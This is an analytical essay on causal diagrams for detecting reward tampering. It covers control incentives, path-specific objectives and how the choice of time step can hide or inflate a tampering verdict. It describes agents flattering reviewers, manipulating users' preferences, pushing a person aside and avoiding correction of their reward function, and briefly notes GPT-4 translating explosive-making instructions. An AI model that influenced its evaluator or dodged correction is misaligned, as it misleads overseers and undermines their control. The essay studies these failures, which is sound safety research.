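One proposed remedy for tampering depends on this unrolling. The agent scores its plans using its current reward function, Z_1, even if the function later changes. In one version, it also plans as if it would control all its later actions and would not observe later changes to the function. The plan's future rewards depend on the future states and Z_1, so the agent gains nothing by changing Z_2. In the grid, this agent gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or stepping on the setting tiles.

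The protection fails if an arrow is added from Z_2 to S_3. The path A_1 → Z_2 → S_3 → R_3 then passes through the evaluator even though Z_1 still does the scoring, so the agent may have a reason to change the evaluator to change the world. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent alters its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

A responsive human evaluator routinely violates the assumption. A reviewer who likes a report may affect the agent's work on the next one by offering more help, extending the deadline or giving the agent access to better data. Carroll and colleagues' model allows for this by giving the evaluator a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state influences both the next state of the environment and the person's next cognitive state.

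In our loop, the arrow from Z_(t−1) to S_t represents the reviewer's help. If we deleted it for privacy, the work would stay at 1 and the reward at 1.4 every week. The true reward in week 3 is 1.736, so the diagram would leave out 0.336, all of which depends on the reviewer's response to earlier work.

An analyst could try to restore privacy by splitting the reviewer into a scorer, which belongs to Z, and a helper, which belongs to S. This works if the scores and the help have separate causes. If the same goodwill produces both, putting it in Z brings back the forbidden arrow, while putting it in S counts flattery that wins the reviewer's goodwill as part of the work.

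*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) makes a similar assumption in another three-step diagram. It divides the world into an input terminal, through which people can change the agent's reward function, and everything else. It omits the arrows from the terminal to the rest of the world at the next step. The paper acknowledges that the same diagram describes both its proposed agent, which has an extra safety layer, and a baseline agent without it. Two agents can have the same arrows but different functions, so unrolling a diagram does not by itself show whether a safeguard is present.

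### What the construction assumes

Unrolling removes a cycle only if the influences that form it take time. For physical systems, *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) requires that influence spread at a finite speed and that no equation force several variables to agree at the same instant. Every arrow in the unrolled graph then leads to a later time, so the graph cannot contain a cycle. Kalinin accepts that cyclic models can still be legitimate descriptions at a coarser level or at equilibrium.

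His main example of an equation without a direction is the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. At equilibrium, the law does not make either pressure or volume the cause of the other. Evaluators can create similar constraints. If a reviewer divides 100 points between two agents, one agent's gain is the other's loss, but neither share comes first. Adding time steps would not help, so we would have to draw the reviewer's decision as a cause of both shares.

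In a live conversation, an agent may adjust its tone as the reviewer's expression changes, while the reviewer reacts to that tone. If each time step lasts ten minutes, S_t and Z_t influence each other within a single step, so the graph again contains a cycle. The analyst must then use steps short enough to separate the reactions or justify leaving out one of the two arrows.

Each variable also needs a date. Reisach and colleagues normally use the time of measurement, but allow for measurements that stand in for an earlier quantity. For example, a survey on Friday may record the trust a reviewer felt on Tuesday, before reading the latest report. If we date that trust to Friday, we may draw a causal arrow to it from a report the reviewer had not yet read.

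Gaps between measurements can also vary. Reisach and colleagues point out that the gaps in medical records depend on the availability of staff and equipment. Similarly, a reviewer might answer one report the next day and another after two weeks. We can number the rounds of review instead of the days, which preserves the order of events but discards the time between them. If the reviewer's goodwill fades during a long gap, the change from Z_1 to Z_2 depends on the gap's length, and the diagram needs a variable for that length.

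## How is a tampering verdict read off the unrolled diagram?

With a copy of every variable for each week, we can trace how an action affects the evaluator and how the evaluator's later states affect the reward. We can reach a graphical verdict, on whether any route from the action to the reward passes through the evaluator, from the arrows alone. A numerical verdict, on how much reward the action produces through such routes, also requires the structural functions, a baseline action and a decision about which arrows count as illegitimate.

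### What the arrows can rule out

The graphical verdict is based on the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues define in *Agent Incentives*. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable X if it can change its reward by using its decision to control X. More exactly, let X_d be the value X would take if the agent chose d, and suppose X takes this value while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually makes. The agent has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, this substitution changes its expected reward for some d.

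The comparison starts from an optimal action, so it detects the rewritten marking scheme that the simple indirect effect missed. If we keep the odd essay but restore the old scheme, the reward disappears.

Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive over X if it would gain from being able to set X at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program had no way to cause it. The newer definition requires that the agent's decision can affect X.

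Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of structural functions produces the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d always equals X, so substituting it changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot affect utility. When the whole path exists, some choice of functions makes X depend on the decision and utility depend on X.

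A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the functions are, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering gives the example of a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, which the agent could alter but would gain nothing by altering.

Our three-week diagram contains the paths A_1 → Z_1 → R_1 and A_1 → S_1 → Z_1 → Z_2 → R_2, among others, so it admits an incentive over every copy of the evaluator. Any evaluator that reacts to the work and affects the score will fail the test the same way, so the test is more useful for checking a redesign. For a recommender that might manipulate its users' opinions, *Agent Incentives* proposes replacing actual clicks with the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. No path then runs from the user's changed opinions to the reward, provided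 the model predicts what the original user would click, without the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

Where a path exists, an experiment on the agent may show whether it matters. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. They prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, and they propose testing for intention by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. One agent had learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. With our reviewer, we could guarantee a generous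 score and check whether the agent still flattered her.

The test can mislead. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn the method.

### Fixing what the agent does later

The graphical theorem covers one decision, but the three-week diagram has three. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) says existing work on incentives is limited to a single agent making a single decision, and Ward and colleagues also leave multiple decisions to future work.

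We judge one action at a time because, if we treated the choice of a whole policy as the one decision, we could not tell from the verdict which week's action did the tampering. To do this, we have to fix a policy for all the later actions. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy the agent currently expects to follow. A_2 and A_3 then become ordinary nodes with structural functions, and A_1 is the only decision left.

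Fixing the agent's later policy turns the information links into A_2 and A_3 into causal arrows. The diagram now contains the directed path A_1 → Z_1 → R_1 → A_2 → S_2 → R_2. Along this path, a more generous reviewer gives a higher score, the agent reacts to the score, and its reaction changes the next report. How much the path contributes depends on the policy we fixed. Suppose flattery adds 1 point to the first score. If the later policy ignores scores, the path contributes nothing. If the agent puts in 0.1 units more effort for each point it received, the second report improves by 0.1. A verdict on the first action therefore depends on an assumption about the second, and we have to repeat the analysis when training changes the policy.

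*MONA* (2025) applies the theorem to one action at a time. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with its proposed method, which trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In ordinary training, the action at step i has a control incentive over the states and rewards at that step and every later one. Under the proposed method, the incentive covers only the current state, reward and approval. The agent gains nothing by influencing the evaluator's future feedback, but it can still gain by impressing the overseer now.

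### From a path to an amount

Carey and colleagues connect the two kinds of verdict in their definition of a control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision would have a nonzero average effect on reward through X. We can tell from the arrows when this effect must be zero, but otherwise we can't tell from them how large it is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

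For a numerical verdict, we can take the total effect and subtract the natural direct effect. This is Pearl's term for the gain from the action when the evaluator stays in its baseline state. In the invented loop from the previous section, an action of a = 1 earned 4.816 over three weeks, of which 3 did not pass through the evaluator. The remaining 1.816, about 38 per cent of the reward, depends on the evaluator's response.

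This 38 per cent includes the reviewer's help with later reports and her honest appreciation of good work, so it isn't yet a measure of tampering. We still have to decide which arrows the reward may legitimately pass along.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues build such a decision into the agent's training. Their path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it earns along permitted arrows only. For an action at time t, the calculation has five steps:

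1. Fix a policy for the later actions and choose a default action as the baseline.
2. From time t onwards, cut the arrows from actions to the delicate state Z and from the robust state S to Z. Keep the arrows from Z to S, to the reward and to later copies of Z.
3. Work out the trajectory Z would follow after the default action.
4. Calculate the total reward for each candidate action, using this baseline trajectory wherever Z is an input.
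5. Choose the action with the highest total.

Strictly, the path-specific effect is this total minus the reward for the default action. That reward is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out does not change their ranking.

The cut applies only to the model that scores the actions. The agent can still influence the real evaluator, but the scoring model contains no directed path from the agent's action to any later Z. The graphical theorem therefore implies that an agent optimal for this objective has no control incentive over Z. It also has no reason to keep Z constant, unlike an agent penalized for every change it causes.

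In the loop, an action of 1 scores 3 under the objective instead of 4.816. Farquhar and colleagues calculate such scores in simulation because experiments alone generally cannot identify these effects over several time steps.

### Where the baseline trajectory comes from

The calculation needs a value of Z for every future step in a world where the agent took the default action. Farquhar and colleagues list three ways to supply these values and show that a fourth gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

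| Choice | Where the values of Z come from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A simulation in which a trusted default policy acts | A good model of the whole system |
| State baseline | A rule for how Z tends to change | Knowledge of the evaluator's normal development |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the initial one | An evaluator that would change little |
| Ordinary objective | The agent's actual policy and its effects | Nothing extra, but the control incentive remains |

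They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the state baseline and fixed state as heuristics. Whichever we choose, the values must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly. Decoupled approval, a method by Uesato and colleagues, takes its baseline from the agent's own policy but samples it separately, so the evaluator rates a different action from the one the agent takes.

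The choice of baseline can change which action scores best. Suppose the score is quality times generosity, and the reviewer's generosity will fall from 1 this week to 0.5 next week whatever the agent does. The agent can submit a report of quality 3 now or one of quality 4 next week. If the baseline holds generosity fixed at 1, the reports score 3 and 4, so waiting is better. If the baseline includes the expected fall, they score 3 and 2, so submitting now is better.

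A more serious objection, from Carroll and colleagues, is that scoring everything by the evaluator's initial state can lock that state in. In their conspiracy example, suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and if he later changes his mind by chance, the system gets more reward for influencing him back.

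A baseline that follows the person's natural development avoids some of this, but it gives no credit for helping the person develop further, and it can still lead to bad influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would not pursue it without encouragement. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate his life at −10 per step. A system that scores outcomes by the preferences he would naturally have kept will still push him into poetry. The system has no incentive to change his preferences, but satisfying the old ones changes them anyway.

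### Which influence to cut

Farquhar and colleagues cut both A → Z and S → Z, which we can call the wide cut, so the action cannot influence the evaluator. Pearl's definition lets us cut any set of arrows, so we could also make a narrow cut that removes only A → Z. This excludes influence that bypasses the work, such as flattery or a bribe, but lets the evaluator respond to the work itself.

An invented extension of the loop shows the difference. Each week the agent submits either good work (a = 1) or weaker work (a = 0.8) with flattery, which adds 1 to the reviewer's generosity. The other equations are unchanged. The totals over three weeks are as follows.

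| Action | Full reward | Narrow cut | Wide cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 4.82 | 4.82 | 3 |
| Weaker work with flattery | 8.39 | 3.85 | 2.4 |

Flattery earns the most reward under the ordinary objective, and both cuts reverse this ranking. The wide cut attributes 1.82 of the good work's reward to influence on the evaluator, while the narrow cut attributes none of it.

The disagreement matters when the agent honestly informs the evaluator. Suppose a reviewer marks ten answers against a key that is wrong on question 7. The agent answers all ten correctly and includes a proof that the key is mistaken. The reviewer reads the proof, corrects the key and awards 10 points. Under the original key, the same answers would have scored 9.

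The tenth point reached the agent along A → S → Z → R. Under the wide cut, we must mark the report with the original key, so this point counts as a gain from tampering. An agent trained on the wide cut would score higher by copying the reviewer's mistake, which earns 10 points under the original key. The narrow cut lets the proof change the key, so the honest report gets all 10 points.

The narrow cut leaves the path A → S → Z → R in place, so by the graphical theorem the agent may still have an incentive to design its work to influence the evaluator. If the agent writes the flattery into the report, the influence travels through S and the narrow cut allows it, whereas sending its proof about question 7 in a separate message influences Z directly from A and counts as tampering. We could give the report's findings and compliments separate nodes and cut only the arrow from compliments to the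 evaluator, but someone would then have to decide which sentences belong to which node.

Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing people can be the main purpose of a system, as with educational assistants and therapy chatbots. For such systems, the wide cut would remove the reward for doing the job. Their own proposal judges policies rather than paths. It accepts a policy only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. This permits influence that the person would welcome in all of those states, but it can be very restrictive, and in the conspiracy example it allows the system only to do nothing.

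### Paths through a later action

Some paths run from the evaluator through one of the agent's later actions. The wide cut removes these paths because the first action can no longer reach the evaluator. Under any other cut, we have to judge whether each one is tampering, because the same sequence of arrows can represent either tampering or a reasonable question.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, suppose the agent always plans with its current reward function but foresees that after a correction it will plan with the new one. The path A_1 → Z_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 then gives it a reason to control Z_2. The reward at R_3 still comes from the original function, so the new function matters only because it determines what the agent will do next. Everitt and colleagues find that the best policy for this agent is to avoid both the user and the setting tiles and keep gathering rocks. This is tampering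 because the agent avoids the correction, even though its reward function stays the same.

In another design by Everitt and colleagues, the agent pursues what the user really wants and treats the user's corrections as evidence of what that is. The corrections can affect its reward only by changing its later actions. Everitt and colleagues apply a general result that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The incentive to seek information is usually welcome, but the agent might also get its information by forcefully interrogating the user.

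The two designs differ in whose goal the later action serves. The agent that learns from corrections pursues the same goal before and after it receives them. The agent that dodges them expects its later self to pursue a different goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore draw its later decisions as belonging to a different agent, and the result about information does not apply. If we replace A_2 with a fixed policy, the diagram no longer shows this difference, so we also need to record which goal the policy serves.

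### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues test their objective in a small simulated world where an agent gets more reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. A short path would give 10, but a person is blocking it, and that person's position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short path.

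An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path. For the path-specific agent, the experiment's scoring model keeps the person fixed on the path, so barging cannot open the short path and the agent takes the long one. The barge and the short walk are separate time steps here because merging them into one action could hide the agent's use of the person's position.

In another variant, the agent has a 0.1 chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. The person is then already in the river, and the agent takes the short path. The agents are also compared on an "oracle" return, which includes a penalty of 11 for barging.

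| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected path-specific reward | Expected oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | Adapts to the person's position | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gives up most of the available reward, as its designers intended. It does this without a penalty for barging, though a penalty would also have worked in this simple world.

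The agent with random actions shows that the verdict applies to each decision separately. Taking the short path after an accident does not count as using the person as a means, because none of the agent's remaining choices can affect the person's position. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, since an agent that refused the short path would have a lower oracle return. The same reasoning is less attractive when applied to an evaluator. If the agent accidentally flatters a reviewer in week 1, her increased generosity becomes the starting point in week 2, and the agent can exploit it without influencing her further.

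### The recommendation experiment

The second experiment uses the recommendation simulation described earlier, with user preferences as the delicate state. The designers are happy for the system to build loyalty through good service. A population of small neural networks learns to predict which articles users will click. Every ten steps, the training process replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This favours networks whose users have become more predictable, even though no network plans to change anyone's tastes.

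Farquhar and colleagues change the selection process so that it scores each network using baseline preferences instead of the preferences that the network's recommendations have produced. The fixed-state version uses the initial preferences. The policy baseline simulates how preferences would have changed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumes that each user comes to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step. They run the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds.

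All three versions reduce preference drift compared with ordinary training. They perform similarly, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. The networks predict clicks about as well as before, and loyalty changes at about the same rate, so the intervention affects the delicate state without interfering much with the rest. It also adds little to training time.

The comparison also includes context swapping, an earlier method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike that moves the networks to a different group of users at every step. It reduces drift at first by slowing learning. Later it makes the networks more accurate, and preferences end up drifting more.

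Some drift remains under every method, even random recommendation, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often than a random one does, so it makes their interests drift faster, whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing a control incentive does not prevent side effects. It makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet. The simulated preferences are not stable. A real user's preferences would not be stable either if the articles that most interested the user also happened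 to be radicalising, because a system could then radicalise the user by recommending articles that interest them.

The legal idea of direct intent makes a similar distinction. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

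Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would have without the system. This includes accidental influence. They imagine a system rewarded only for behaving randomly. It has no control incentive because its reward does not depend on the user, but its random behaviour may still change what the user wants.

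Tampering means gaining reward through the influence, so the narrower definition is the relevant one. An analyst who wants to protect the evaluator also needs the broader one. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove but may be reasonable to assume for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code of a reward function. A reviewer who reads the agent's work every week is much harder to isolate.

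## Does the verdict change with the time step?

The reviewer's diagram had one copy of each variable per week, but we could as easily have drawn one per day or per month. In a brief discussion of this choice, Everitt and colleagues accept that time may be continuous, and suggest that dividing it into sufficiently fine steps "should make little difference". They do not test this assumption, and we know of no published study that tests it for tampering diagrams. Most of the examples below are therefore invented, supported by the work of statisticians who have met the same problem in medicine, psychology and economics.

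An analyst can coarsen a diagram by subsampling, which keeps only some time points and can hide tampering. The analyst can also average several time points into one summary variable, which can make tampering appear where there is none.

### An influence that fits inside one step

Suppose the agent flatters the evaluator on Monday, she feels generous on Tuesday, and the score she writes that evening reaches the agent on Wednesday. Her generosity lasts only a day. With daily steps, the diagram contains the path A_Mon → Z_Tue → R_Wed. If we keep only Monday, Wednesday and Friday, Tuesday's copy of Z disappears, and Wednesday's copy does not depend on the flattery. The only arrow left from Monday's action is A_Mon → R_Wed, which does not pass through the evaluator, so the graphical test appears to rule out any incentive to influence her.

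Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016) give the general rule in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*. If we keep every u-th time step, the coarse graph has an arrow from X to Y exactly when the fine graph has a directed path of u arrows from X to Y. They assume that influences along different paths do not exactly cancel. Here u is 2. The path from action to score has two arrows, so it becomes a single arrow. No two-arrow path leads from the action to the reviewer's generosity, because the generosity does not persist.

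In their example, a variable V3 influences V2 only through V1, but the subsampled graph has an arrow straight from V3 to V2. An analyst who wanted to control V2 would think they had to intervene on both V1 and V3, when intervening on V1 would be enough. With our reviewer, the same mistake would lead the analyst to examine the agent's reports and leave the reviewer unprotected.

We also cannot infer from the coarse graph what it leaves out. If Monday's action had improved the work on Tuesday, and the work had raised Wednesday's score, the path would have been A_Mon → S_Tue → R_Wed. Subsampling would again leave only A_Mon → R_Wed, so honest work and flattery would produce the same diagram. Hyttinen and colleagues cite a proof by Danks and Plis that the coarse structure generally does not determine the fine one, even with unlimited data and a known sampling rate.

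Subsampling can also link two variables at the same moment although neither affects the other. Suppose a message the agent sends on Tuesday improves Wednesday's report and makes the reviewer more generous on Wednesday. In a record without Tuesdays, good reports and generosity will occur together, and an analyst may conclude that the reviewer is only responding to good work. *Effective connectivity* calls this the "missing time problem" and illustrates it with three time series in which the third influences the second and the second influences the first, each with a delay. When the series are observed at a coarser interval, the first two seem to influence each other instantaneously.

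The agent's own actions between time points can also go unrecorded. "Submit an honest report every Monday" fits both an agent that never flatters anyone and one that flatters the reviewer every Tuesday. Sun and Crawford (2023) describe the medical version of this problem in *The role of discretization scales in causal inference with continuous-time treatment*. A patient's opioid dose may change continuously while researchers record it only at clinic visits, so one recorded treatment plan matches many actual ones, which may have different effects. They call the gap between the true effect and the quantity a researcher would calculate from the recorded time points "identification bias." This bias can persist even with infinitely many patients, because more data from the same time points doesn't show what happened between them.

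### An average can create a path

Reisach and colleagues use an example about aspirin to show how averaging can mislead. A person takes aspirin at time 0, which cures a headache at time 2. A separate headache at time 8 keeps the person away from work at time 10. If we average the two headaches into one variable, aspirin affects the average and the average affects absence, so the graph contains the path aspirin → headache → absence. But the aspirin has no effect on absence, because it wore off before the second headache. A standard algorithm for learning graphs from such data would also draw an arrow from absence back to headache, although the absence came after both headaches.

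We can adapt the example to an evaluator. On Monday the agent submits a report with an amount W of flattery, which raises the reviewer's leniency on Tuesday by W. The effect is gone by Friday, when her leniency is u, a number that depends only on how her week went. The score she gives that day equals u, so the flattery earns no reward. A daily diagram has an arrow from the flattery to Tuesday's leniency and another from Friday's leniency to the score, but no path from the flattery to the score.

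Suppose the analyst has only the average leniency for the week, L = (W + u)/2. The graph of the averages contains the path W → L → score, and the estimated effects are misleading too. Because u = 2L − W, a regression of the score on L and W fits perfectly, with a coefficient of 2 on leniency and −1 on flattery. One unit of flattery raises L by 0.5, so the analyst calculates an effect of 0.5 × 2 = 1 through leniency and a direct effect of −1. The total is correctly zero, but the analyst would report that flattery raised the score by one point by softening the reviewer and lowered it by one point some other way, when neither happened.

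Aggregating data over time can also make a one-way effect look like a two-way loop, as Tiao and Wei showed in 1976 (cited in *The Granularity Paradox*, 2026). Delayed effects then appear as associations within a single period, which obscures their direction. An analyst with monthly figures might therefore unroll a loop between agent and evaluator even though the evaluator's judgments never changed the agent's work.

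Aggregation can also weaken a real effect, at a rate that depends on the system. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) measures the strength of directional influence between time series when an analyst sums data over several periods, such as by adding daily returns into weekly ones. The table gives the strength per period relative to the original data.

| Periods summed | Fast system | Slow system |
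|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.817 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.280 |

In the slow system, a little aggregation makes the direction clearer, but more aggregation removes it. According to the paper, an effect's disappearance in coarser data does not show that the finer result was spurious. The useful test is whether the effect shrinks by as much as a fitted model predicts. If evidence of flattery is strong in daily data and absent in monthly data, we should ask how much evidence a real effect would have left in the monthly data.

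Averaged variables can sometimes support causal claims. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) studies pairs of time series in which each value depends linearly on earlier ones, and gives conditions under which setting one coarse variable can be said to change another without reference to particular times. An analyst has to check such conditions before inferring a causal path from the averages.

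### Folding a later decision into the environment

Coarsening can also remove one of the agent's decisions. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the path A_1 → Z_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 gives an agent that foresees a correction to its reward function a reason to prevent it. The reward function affects the grid only through the agent's next action, so the diagram satisfies the privacy assumption.

Suppose we double the time step and keep only steps 1 and 3. A_1 remains a decision, while A_2 becomes part of the rule that produces S_3. A_2 depended on Z_2, which had carried over from Z_1, so S_3 now depends on Z_1. The coarse diagram needs the arrow Z_1 → S_3, which the privacy assumption forbids. With this arrow, the reward function seems to move rocks, even though nothing in the grid has changed.

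An analyst with only the coarse diagram could not tell this arrow from one that represents a real influence of the evaluator on the environment, such as a reviewer helping with the next report.

If an agent plans as if its reward function will never change, A_2 does not respond to Z_2 in its plan, so folding A_2 into the environment creates no arrow from Z_1 to S_3. The coarse diagrams therefore make this agent and the one that foresees corrections appear to be in different environments, although the fine diagrams show that they differ in how they plan.

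### A share that grows with the number of steps

Changing the time step can change the graphical verdict when a path disappears, and it can change the numerical verdict even when every variable persists and the model is correct at every step length. An invented example with three variables shows how the numerical verdict changes: the flattery in a report (W), the reviewer's leniency (E) and a running score (G). There is no feedback from E to W, so any change in the verdict comes from the time step alone.

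In one unit of time, each variable keeps 0.9 of its value. W also adds 0.2 of its value to E and 0.3 to G, and E adds 0.5 of its value to G. The equations are:

- W_(t+1) = 0.9W_t
- E_(t+1) = 0.9E_t + 0.2W_t
- G_(t+1) = 0.9G_t + 0.3W_t + 0.5E_t

Every variable starts at a baseline of 0, and the agent raises W to 1 at time 0. The last column of the table shows the score when we hold leniency at 0 throughout.

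| Time | W | E | G | G with E held at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.486 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.6561 | 0.5832 | 1.3608 | 0.8748 |

After four units, the total effect of the flattery on the score is 1.3608, of which 0.486 (35.7 per cent) depends on the reviewer's leniency.

Suppose another analyst uses steps of two units. Applying the equations twice gives the coefficients for the longer step. Each variable keeps 0.81 of its value, W adds 0.36 to E and 0.64 to G, and E adds 0.9 to G. Two such steps produce the same total of 1.3608, but only one path now runs through leniency, with W raising E in the first step and E raising G in the second. This path contributes 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324, or 23.8 per cent of the total. An analyst who uses a single step of four units has no intermediate copy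 of E, so the share through leniency is zero.

We can derive the share for any number of steps n, each lasting s = 4/n units. We assume the same process runs continuously between the time points. During a step, each variable then keeps 0.9^s of its value, W adds 0.9^s × s × 0.2/0.9 to E, and E adds 0.9^s × s × 0.5/0.9 to G. With s = 2, these formulas give the 0.36 and 0.9 above.

A path through leniency goes from W to E in one step and from E to G in a later step, so there are n(n − 1)/2 such paths. Each contributes 0.9^4 × s² × 0.1/0.81, which equals 1.296/n². Together they contribute 0.648 × (1 − 1/n). Dividing by the total effect of 1.3608 gives their share, 0.476 × (1 − 1/n).

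| Number of steps | Length of each step | Effect through leniency | Remaining effect | Share through leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.3608 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.324 | 1.0368 | 23.8% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.432 | 0.9288 | 31.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.486 | 0.8748 | 35.7% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.7938 | 41.7% |
| Limit | 0 | 0.648 | 0.7128 | 47.6% |

Suppose an auditor calls it tampering when more than 30 per cent of the reward comes through the evaluator. The agent passes with one or two time steps and fails with three or more, even though its behaviour, the reviewer's behaviour and the final score are the same in every row.

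The time step could also change what a path-specific objective trains an agent to do. That objective scores the flattering report by the effect it would have if leniency stayed at its baseline. Suppose an honest report would raise the score by 0.9 without affecting the reviewer. With three steps, flattery scores 0.9288, so the agent prefers it. With four, flattery scores 0.8748, so the agent prefers honesty.

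The share rises because, in a diagram, we can hold leniency at its baseline only at the time points we have drawn. Between those points, leniency can still increase and raise the score. This happens even with one-unit steps. Of the 0.3 that W appears to add directly to G during a unit, about 0.056 passes through E.

*Time to Intervene* (Ryan and Hamaker, 2021) describes the comparison we would ideally make. A "pulse" changes a variable at one moment, and a "press" holds it at a chosen value over an interval. The paper defines the direct effect in continuous time as the effect of a pulse to the cause while the mediator, the variable in the middle, is pressed at every moment. In our example, where the mediator is leniency, this gives 0.7128, the limit in the table. The two-step diagram holds leniency fixed at only one moment.

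With only a few observations, the analysis can greatly understate the share of the effect that passes through leniency. Suppose, as an extreme case, that flattery could raise the score only by making the reviewer more lenient, so the true share is 100 per cent. The calculated effect through leniency would still be 0.648 × (1 − 1/n), but the total would fall to 0.648, so the calculated share would be 1 − 1/n. That is half with one intermediate observation of her leniency and three quarters with three.

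Epidemiologists expect the same problem in their data. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* considers the hypothesis that nutrition affects the risk of type II diabetes entirely through body mass index. If researchers measured body mass index on only a few occasions, only part of the effect would appear to pass through it. We should expect the same underestimate from a tampering audit that records the evaluator's state only a few times per training run.

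The simple formula depends on all three variables fading at the same rate. If the rates differed, the share would follow another curve but would still be zero with one step.

### Barging in one move

In Farquhar and colleagues' barging experiment, the agent pushed a person into the river in one step and took the newly opened short path in the next. We can combine these moves into a single action, "barge and take the short path", and let the agent choose between it and the long path. The real rewards are still 10 and 1.

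Training a path-specific agent requires a reward function for the combined action, and there are at least two reasonable ways to write one. The first uses the person's position after the barge, so the action earns 10 if the person is then in the river and 0 if they are still on the path. The second uses only the action and the person's starting position, so barging and taking the short path earns 10 when the person starts on the path. The path-specific objective keeps the person on the path when it calculates each reward.

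| Action | Real reward | Path-specific score, using the later position | Path-specific score, using the starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge and take the short path | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent takes the long path with the first function, as it did in the original experiment, but barges with the second. The person started on the path, so holding the starting position at its baseline changes nothing. The combined action now includes the influence of the person's later position, so there is no arrow left for the objective to cut.

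Both functions fit the same data. They differ only when the agent barges and the person stays on the path, which never happens in this world because a barge always puts the person in the river. We couldn't determine which function is right from any number of recorded episodes, but we could if we knew that a person on the path blocks the way. If barging sometimes failed, we would see failed barges followed by no reward, and the data would support the function that uses the later position.

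Merging time steps can also leave the evaluator out of the model. If "flatter the reviewer, then submit" is one action, a designer may record its reward as a property of the action and leave out the reviewer's mood. If flattering and submitting are separate steps, the reviewer's mood after the flattery becomes an input to the score, and the objective can hold that mood at its baseline.

### Effects that change sign with the interval

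So far, the time step has changed how much of an effect passes through the evaluator. Ryan and Hamaker show that the interval between observations can also change an effect's sign. In their example, stress, anxiety, self-consciousness and physical discomfort influence one another. At intervals of one hour, stress and anxiety have small positive effects on later discomfort, of 0.05 and about 0.08. At half an hour, both effects are strongly negative, and stress has the stronger effect.

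Both sets of numbers describe the same process. Squaring the matrix of half-hour effects gives the matrix of one-hour effects, so each one-hour effect combines several half-hour effects. For example, anxiety now can affect discomfort in an hour through stress, self-consciousness, anxiety or discomfort half an hour from now.

Ryan and Hamaker argue that these numbers, which psychologists often read as direct effects, are total effects over the interval. In their system, anxiety immediately and strongly reduces discomfort, while its indirect influences build up more slowly and increase it. Stress has no immediate influence on discomfort, so its apparent direct effect at one hour passes entirely through other variables.

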